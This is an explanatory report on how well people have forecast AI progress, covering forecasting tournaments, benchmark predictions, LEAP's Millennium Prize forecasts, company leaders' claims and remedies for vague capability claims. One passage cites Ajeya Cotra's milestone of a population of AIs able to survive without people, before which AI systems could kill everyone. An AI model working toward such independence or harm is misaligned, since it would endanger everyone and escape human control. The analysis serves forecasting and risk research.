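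Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all 169 participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend formula, which uses no information from announcements. Many questions were easy for the formulas because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

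The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on the risk of human extinction to trust. They found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and views on any of the long-run risks. The tournament therefore did not show that either people who are very worried about AI or people who are relaxed about it are better forecasters.

More of the questions have a 2030 deadline. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming one person as the judge makes the question easy to settle, but it means forecasters are partly predicting what Bostrom will mean by "AGI".

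### Other contests

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in contests commissioned in 2021 by Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also discusses these contests, which asked for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH, and the median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, close to the 52% forecast for 2025. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. The result fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which tests whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberate tampering.

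Steinhardt, who works on AI himself, had been surprised by how high the MATH forecasts were. The forecasts he gathered for 2023 were more accurate, though the scores on MATH and MMLU again exceeded them.

An older contest seems to have gone better, but its score alone gives little idea of how much the forecasters knew about AI. Between December 2018 and December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, an annual report on the field, collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives an average Brier score of 0.146 for the questions resolved by then, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. A forecaster would score about 0.146 by giving 62% to the right answer every time. But if 18% of the questions resolved "yes", someone who knew only that could have got about the same score by answering 18% to every question.

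Epoch AI compared the results at the end of 2025 with the median forecasts from the AI Digest survey that was open when OpenAI announced o3.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
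| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well, but that gives little reason to trust their early dates for human-level AI. Within the survey, people who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The 2022 tournament had a similar result for views on long-run risk.

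Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. This expectation helped make the forecast 20 points too low.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings under the framework it had published in 2023. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise in cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge accuracy by. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025.

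In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. More than a third placed its arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and several of the predicted dates had already passed. In 1965, for example, the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

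Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates looked much like everyone else's. Katja Grace, who later led the large surveys of AI researchers, found in 2016 that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their study is therefore poor evidence that expertise doesn't help.

People have often predicted human-level AI, a vaguely defined event, too early, and have expected AI to reach exact benchmark scores later than it did. Vague definitions may encourage optimism, but the two sets of forecasts also come from different eras. The overdue predictions mostly came from an era when AI progressed slowly, and the benchmark forecasts came from one when it progressed fast. Most recent dates for human-level AI have not yet passed, so nobody can tell whether the wording or the era made the difference.

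### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one since it announced the prizes in 2000. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

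On 20 November 2026, fourteen months after the survey closed, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The next day, two organisations that develop the checking software and its mathematical library endorsed the proof. By early September, OpenAI had already announced a solution to another of the seven problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Mathematicians and AI models had also worked together on that solution, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026).

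LEAP's 2027 question will still almost certainly resolve to no. It counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. Under the institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018), it will not consider a solution until a suitable outlet has published it, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, lists these conditions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that a computer check is not enough for the institute, which also wants mathematicians to understand the proof.

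For the answer to be yes by the end of 2030, a solution would need to be published by the end of 2028. Even that might be too late, because the institute took more than seven years after publication to recognise the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem already solved.

Mayland found the two-year rule and put the 2027 probability at only 2%. If the question resolves to no, his Brier score will be 0.0004 and the median expert's 0.01, both almost perfect. But if a reader took these forecasts as the chance that AI would help to solve such a problem by 2027, the event has already happened, and the scores are 0.96 and 0.81, close to the worst possible. The question was carefully written and the forecasters answered it well, yet their numbers would have badly misled anyone who saw only a headline about AI and mathematics.

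How much help AI must give is also open to interpretation. Under LEAP's rules, five specialists would have to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI." Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That suggestion would probably qualify. Among news reports, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credited Claude with the solution, while AIAIAI.FYI wrote that Alpöge had produced the proof.

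The proof probably would not count under a stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), because of Alpöge's guidance. The question requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035 when 17 people had answered. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters did not expect *anyone* to solve the next problem until September 2031, according to the page for an older question, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020).

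LEAP's forecasts of easier mathematics also look low. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%. By September 2026, the leading models had solved almost all of its problems.

### Company leaders' records

The panel could have considered a claim that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in January 2025. He said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, a competitor, announced a solution about two months after Hassabis's window closed in July 2026, so he was nearly right about the date, though not about which company would make the announcement.

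Nobody seems to have scored company leaders on a full set of their predictions, as the Forecasting Research Institute scored its participants. Their accuracy in individual cases varies. Musk was far too early about self-driving almost every year, Amodei was some months early about code at Anthropic, and Hassabis was close. A forecaster who ignored company leaders would have done well on cars and badly on mathematics. People also remember striking successes and failures more easily than dull predictions, so the usual reliability of leaders can't be judged from a handful of well-known cases.

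AI leaders' boldest claims are still unresolved. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that these leaders predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, far earlier than most of its experts expect.

### Do aggregate forecasts lean low?

The 2022 tournament, Steinhardt's first contest and the AI Digest survey produced median forecasts or group probabilities on 13 benchmark questions, counting the Olympiad as one. AI did better than expected on 11 of them. If a fair coin had decided whether AI did better or worse than expected on each question, it would have done better on 11 or more about once in 90 tries.

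Counting each score separately overstates the evidence, because the same models raised many of the scores and two of the errors were tiny. It is safer to count each contest as one observation. The forecasts in all three contests leaned low, which would happen by chance one time in eight. LEAP's forecasts for programming scores, FrontierMath and METR's task lengths also leaned low, though they overlap with the other evidence. Aggregate forecasts have probably underestimated AI's benchmark scores, but how much depends heavily on who is forecasting, and the AI Digest group was nearly right on average.

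Aggregate forecasts can also hide the people who expected the progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the hard programming test was low, but the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030. The institute wants to identify whoever proves most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics.

LEAP's panellists have raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they estimated it on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. One upward revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was biased, since new evidence moves even unbiased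 forecasts up or down. But forecasters who expect their next revision to be upwards should raise their forecasts now.

None of this shows that forecasts of AI *risk* are too low. A benchmark score can rise faster than anyone expected without making a catastrophe more likely, and very few forecasting questions about harm have been resolved. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

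### Did vague claims cause the errors?

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, though they would have overestimated it if they had simply believed what companies say. A company's claim can still raise a forecast that ends up too low. Suppose a forecaster would have given an event a 20% chance, but says 30% after hearing a chief executive predict it. If the event then happens, the forecast was too low, but the claim moved it in the right direction.

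Forecasters' written reasons show that claims affect their forecasts. In LEAP's survey, people who gave high probabilities for a Millennium problem often cited Hassabis's statement as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly did not mention it or dismissed what companies say. One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

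Mayland called Hassabis's statement "the biggest factor" in his forecast. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and had expected others to give the statement more weight. We can't attribute that whole difference to the statement, because Mayland also expected very powerful AI by 2040. People who are already optimistic may also be more likely to remember and cite an optimistic statement, so the pattern in the panel's reasons doesn't prove that the statement raised anyone's forecast.

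#### Discounting after past hype

Vague claims could also make forecasts too low, if forecasters learn to ignore companies. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of solving a famous problem within two years, and a chief executive then says it will. If the executive had a 50% chance of saying so if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false, the forecast should rise to 53%. If years of loose predictions have convinced the forecaster that the chance of a false claim is 40% instead of 5%, the forecast rises to only 12%. One executive's hype can therefore reduce the effect of another executive's well-founded warning.

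Past hype may have led the forecasters who gave low estimates to dismiss corporate statements. But nobody has tested this, and some may have just thought Hassabis was wrong about the mathematics.

#### Base rates and the fine print

Forecasters' reliance on history explains at least as much. Many LEAP panelists who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). From the survey to the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040, that chance is 9%, 19% and 46%. The median expert said 10%, 20% and 60%.

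The first two match closely, as they would if AI made no difference to the pace before 2030. This may be a coincidence, since the panel was forecasting only solutions that involved AI, and many of its members were also thinking about the two-year rule. Mayland also thought a rate of one in 25 years was too generous, because some of the problems were already over a century old when the institute announced its prizes. But a forecaster could have arrived at the near dates without deciding whether to believe any company's claims.

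Reliance on base rates could also explain the results of the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters expected less change than experts in both AI and climate technology. Vague claims about AI would not explain their lower forecasts for carbon capture.

Superforecasters sometimes expect AI to reach a milestone sooner than experts do. In early 2026, the LEAP panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median expert said 2030. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), many of the superforecasters thought an early AI win would mean little because the human score dates from 2024, many questions concern data-rich subjects such as the weather, and developers can keep entering new systems until one gets lucky. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions,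 so it has an interest in this interpretation, but the reasons it quotes are sensible. They suggest that careful forecasters move their predictions earlier or later depending on the details of a test.

#### Knowledge of AI

Superforecasters may also have known too little about AI in 2022, though knowing more seems only to have reduced the error. On average, experts gave the four AI results more than twice the probability that superforecasters did, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claims that AI experts have generally predicted the field's course better. But the experts' probabilities were also too low, and Steinhardt had been more doubtful than the forecasters he hired. On the Millennium question, the medians for 2030 were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters.

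#### What the o3 announcement did

The AI Digest survey comes closest to measuring how an announcement changes forecasts. The people who answered after OpenAI announced o3 expected higher FrontierMath scores and seem to have been more accurate overall. The AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st of all 413 forecasters, but 8th of the 138 who answered before the announcement. So 12% of the later group (33 people) ranked above him, compared with 5% of the earlier group (7 people).

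This suggests the announcement helped, even though OpenAI had not explained how it got o3's score. But people chose when to answer, and the later group may have included better forecasters or put in more effort. OpenAI also announced test results, so the survey can't isolate the effect of vague words.

### An experiment on vague claims

None of these records isolates the effect of a vague claim, but an experiment could. Researchers would give all participants the same facts about an AI system and the same precisely worded questions, and randomly assign them to groups. One group would see no statement from the company. Another would read the company's statement that AI "will soon transform mathematics", and a third would read its statement that a named system will solve a particular problem by a given date. Other groups would read the same statements from a scientist with no stake in the company.

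The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of the vague claim. Comparing speakers would show whether people discount claims made by companies. Some participants could also read about several failed predictions by other companies before forecasting. If they responded less to the new statement, that would mean past hype makes people more sceptical.

Such an experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift, if forecasts within a group have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. LEAP's Millennium survey had 335 experts and superforecasters, so splitting them into two groups would reliably detect only shifts of about 8 points or more. The survey also had 1,022 members of the public, enough for two groups of 390, but they might respond to claims differently from experts.

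The researchers would learn immediately whether vague claims change forecasts. To learn whether the claims make forecasts less accurate, they would have to wait for the outcomes. They would also need questions from several fields, such as robotics, medicine and programming, because if all the questions came from one field, a single surprisingly good model could make every optimistic claim look helpful.

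A trial run with AI forecasters could be very cheap. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecaster that took five minutes and cost $8 to estimate whether the common cold could become half as common by 2040. Researchers could run such a system hundreds of times on the same question, with and without a company's statement among its sources. They would need statements that the underlying model had not seen in training. The results would show only how AI forecasters respond to hype, and people might respond quite differently.

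## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases can be compared by what was loose in the claim, who judged the outcome, and whether the claim entered forecasts as evidence, as a definition or as the test of whether a forecast came true. In the last column, "too high" means that a forecast gives a capability too much probability or too early a date.

| Case | What could stretch | Who judged the outcome | Route into forecasts | Likely error |
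|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles | How much human help the vehicle gets and where it can drive | Nobody official, but anyone could check most of the dates | Evidence, sometimes definition | Too high |
| o3 on FrontierMath | The version of the model and its computing power | OpenAI, then Epoch AI | Evidence | Too high for the model the public could use |
| Hours of unaided work | How often the agent succeeds and how long a person would take | The company for its own runs, METR for time horizons | Evidence | Too high if a reader mistakes running time for a time horizon |
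| Automated research intern | How often it succeeds and how much direction it gets | OpenAI | Evidence and test | Too high for an intern that works reliably alone |
| AGI by announcement | What "AGI" means and who speaks for the company | The platform, going by the company's words | Test | Unscoreable as a forecast of AGI |
| AGI by written criteria | Which tests or jobs stand for AGI | Metaculus or LEAP's panel | Definition and test | Unscoreable until the questions resolve |
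| Governments on human-level AI | "Approach human reasoning" and "Super Intelligence" | Nobody | Evidence in Brussels, definition in Washington | Unscoreable |
| Danger levels | Words such as "meaningful", and whether the company has seen the ability or only suspects it | The company | All three | Too high if a reader mistakes a precaution for a finding |

In five of the eight cases, the company that made the claim also judged it or could settle it with an announcement. The exceptions are the cases involving vehicles, written criteria and governments.

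Most of the "too high" entries describe a reader who interprets loose wording strictly, and don't measure what forecasters believed. The panels and tournaments with known results mostly underestimated AI's benchmark scores. The cases also attracted attention because people disputed the claims. Precise company claims that proved correct gave people less to write about, so these cases can't show how often company claims mislead.

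### Who fixed the meaning, and when

Musk's promise of a million robotaxis by 2020 needed almost no interpretation. Forecasters who believed it were badly wrong, but they could see within two years that it had failed and give less weight to the next such promise.

OpenAI set its research intern goal in October 2025 and, on the day it announced success, published the definition it had used. A forecaster who had given the goal an 80% chance would get an excellent Brier score of 0.04 but still not know whether the agents could reliably finish a three-day task. The headline of one news report, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026), described the intern's tasks as "menial", though OpenAI's definition included work that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

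Metaculus wrote its criteria for weakly general AI in 2020, before today's models existed, so no company could adjust them to suit a product. But the forecast date now depends heavily on when AI will pass a test on an old Atari game. Even if forecasters predict that perfectly, their date could be too late for a reader who wants to know when AI will do most office work.

A forecaster can respond to the carmakers by checking their record, and to Metaculus by reading the criteria. OpenAI's announcement is harder to use because the company holds the missing information.

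### What can be said for vague claims

Company staff often know things they cannot publish. OpenAI said in early August that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, more than three weeks before it described its main evidence. If it had waited until it could be exact, outsiders would have had less warning.

But secrecy explains only some of the vagueness. When Demis Hassabis spoke about the Millennium problems, he kept his company's method secret but still gave a target and a rough deadline. Similarly, OpenAI could have said how often its intern would need to succeed and still kept its training method secret.

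Insiders can also be wrong about their own work. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR found a gain in a later study, so the trial is weak evidence about today's agents. But it shows that honest users can misjudge even whether a tool helps or hinders them, which is a reason to want measurements as well as the impressions of a company's staff.

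A better argument for listening to companies is that they have sometimes been right when forecasters were too cautious. Hassabis was nearly right about mathematics, and Dario Amodei's prediction about code at Anthropic was only months early. But their claims were useful because both men gave dates, and Amodei also gave a percentage. The claim that "AI will transform mathematics" would have been right about the direction, but it would not have helped anyone choose between 2026 and 2040. Getting the direction right is also easy in a field that keeps improving. Musk's claims about self-driving cars would count as right by that standard, because the cars did get better.

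The most convincing defence is that an exact test chosen early may be the wrong one. The biosecurity experts' virology test had a clear score but an uncertain connection to real attacks. The Loebner Prize had stopped before Metaculus asked about its silver medal. Tests can also become too easy. Sarma and colleagues describe how the best score on MMLU, a set of exam questions meant to be hard for years, rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the test was barely useful for comparing them.

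*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Some forecasting questions can be settled quickly and objectively but may have little to do with the risk, while the questions that matter most may take decades to settle.

Ajeya Cotra proposes an alternative milestone to AGI, a population of AIs that could survive without people. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that AI systems would have to reach this point before they could kill everyone and survive. Unlike playing an Atari game, the milestone is therefore tied to a particular danger. Cotra still expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining humans are.

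Exact definitions also have blurry edges and can become outdated, but people can usually see when that has happened. Anyone who reads Metaculus's list can find the Atari game and decide to ignore the date. Von der Leyen's phrase "approach human reasoning" will never become outdated in this way, because it didn't commit her to any particular test. Vague words are good enough for naming a subject or giving an early warning, but a company that announces it has met a goal should be able to say what the goal was.

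### When a forecast changes the outcome

A company's prediction can also come true partly because people believed it, as happened with Moore's law. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment or make people complacent.

A single capability claim can easily be counted twice as evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate both investment in AI and the shift towards earlier forecasts as highly robust signals. Each may well be informative, but if a chief executive's claim persuades investors to spend more and forecasters to choose earlier dates, both signals partly reflect that same claim.

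Warnings about danger also affect outcomes, though sometimes less than people expect. After its August warning about Astra, OpenAI restricted work on the model. OpenAI examined the computing power it used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. In the following week, the share of its chips working on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A forecast that the warning would slow all of OpenAI's research to the same extent would have been wrong, at least for that week.

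If a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, the forecast can look like a false alarm. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies or levels of investment. A forecaster might give a 10% chance of a serious attack without new safeguards and 3% with them. But only one of those policies happens, so nobody can directly score the forecast for the other.

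Capability claims may also influence governments less than they influence investors. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has passed professional exams and topped one benchmark after another, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Publish the definition before the deadline

OpenAI had more than ten months to define its intern. If it had promised at the start that the intern would complete at least half of all two-day tasks without help, it would have struggled to announce success on its published data, because people had stepped in on more than half of even the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Those data covered earlier months, so OpenAI would have needed to test its newest agents to find out whether they met that standard. An early definition would have helped people who believed Musk's promise of a million robotaxis much less,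 because that promise was already clear.

The company bears much of the risk of a clear definition, because it makes failure obvious. The legal risk may be small, since American law can protect an exact goal as well as a vague one, but embarrassment is harder to avoid.

Good definitions are also hard to write. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, report that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. They used AI to write 1,499 questions and had an expert check 100 of them after the deadlines. The expert annulled three, two of them because the sources named in the rules did not publish the necessary data. Question writers who name a source can't be sure it will still publish the data they need when the deadline comes.

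#### Ask several questions about one idea

Metaculus has tried combining several forecasts into an AGI Readiness Index, which runs from −100 to 100 and is meant to express how ready the world will be for AGI. To design it, workshop participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and proposed questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They narrowed these down to eight, including one about a public list of AI safety incidents, and each participant divided ten points among the eight questions to weight them.

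The same approach would make the weakly general AI forecast easier to understand. Suppose AI has already passed three of the four tests and has a 30% chance of passing the last one by some date. Its chance of passing all four by then is also 30%, but its average chance across the tests is 82.5%. Someone who saw only the 30% might think AI had barely started on the list, while someone who saw only the 82.5% might think it had nearly met the requirements. Four separate forecasts would show that AI had only one test left to pass.

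Von der Leyen could also have improved her speech by addressing several questions separately, such as what she expected in mathematics and what she expected in office work, which turned out very differently.

An index of forecasting questions takes more work and adds another set of judgments. Somebody has to write and resolve every question, and Metaculus accepts that the weights may be "vibes-based". Karger and colleagues recommend indicators that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to each other. But AI benchmarks are often closely related to each other, because one better model can raise all the scores at once.

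#### Use independent resolvers

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They want outsiders to rebuild influential forecasting models, change the assumptions and look for ways the predictions could fail. They would spread this work across universities, civil society and governments so that it doesn't depend on any one institution.

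An independent judgment would have mattered most for the research intern and the danger levels, where the companies interpreted their own words. Epoch AI did test o3 independently, but it published its lower score four months after OpenAI's announcement, and forecasters used OpenAI's higher score in the meantime. Epoch would have needed access to the model before the launch to prevent that.

Independent evaluation also costs money, and AI companies may be the ones willing to pay for it, as OpenAI was for the FrontierMath benchmark. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments and charities to fund evaluators steadily instead of through one-off grants.

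AI could reduce the time it takes to resolve questions. The expert hired by Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. At that rate, all 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. The automated resolver made only four mistakes on the 100 questions the expert checked, but it annulled only one of the three it should have. It combined three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with an Anthropic model to break ties, and the Gemini copies alone would not have annulled any question in the full set.

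Newer models may do better, and few of these questions were about AI. Still, a resolver that rarely annuls questions is a poor choice for vague claims, because questions about them often should be annulled.

#### Open up internal measurements

AI companies could record how many experiments their agents run, how often the agents make mistakes and what kinds of research problems people give them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on standard formats now, even if they keep the data private at first, so that they can later share it with regulators or trusted evaluators. OpenAI goes further in one respect, because it thinks the law should require companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

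Shared measurements could have helped outsiders interpret Google DeepMind's two statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. They might also have shown whether OpenAI's intern could do long tasks reliably or only occasionally.

A company that publishes such data when others don't may help its competitors and draw attention from regulators, so Sarma and colleagues suggest industry commitments or agreements arranged by governments. Companies might also manipulate the numbers, for example by leaving more agents running to raise the count of agent-workdays.

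The measurements need definitions as well. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider long timelines once AI has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. That could mean half of the tasks, half of the working hours or half of the code, and a company would reach these three points at very different times. The argument over Amodei's 90% figure has already shown how much the choice of measure matters.

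#### Forecast the capability and the announcement separately

Metaculus, in the title of its question on weakly general AI, asks when somebody will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system. If a company built one in 2027 and kept it secret until 2029, the date under that wording would be 2029. Someone worried about what AI can do inside a company would want the earlier date, while an investor might care more about the later one.

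Separate questions would help most with the AGI markets, where traders with very different views of AGI can accept the same price. They would also have made LEAP's Millennium Prize forecasts much easier to interpret. LEAP could have asked separately when AI would help to produce a correct proof and when the Clay Institute would recognise it.

Somebody still has to find out when the capability first existed, which may require access to the company's records and may take years. Karger and colleagues propose a method called *reciprocal scoring* to give forecasters feedback sooner. Organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the median forecast of another. The teams can learn within days how well they did, even if the event is decades away.

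Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other has a weakness when they have all heard the same company claim. Two teams that both raise their forecasts to 60% after reading it will predict each other perfectly, even if the claim is empty. Karger and colleagues recognise the general problem and treat agreement between forecasters as a weaker standard than accuracy about events. They would trust agreement only where it also helps to predict events that people can check.

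Some of these remedies may take too long. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the institutions they propose would come too late if AGI arrives within a few years. A company can publish a definition much sooner than a government can set up an independent evaluator, and a prediction market can change a misleading question title in a day.
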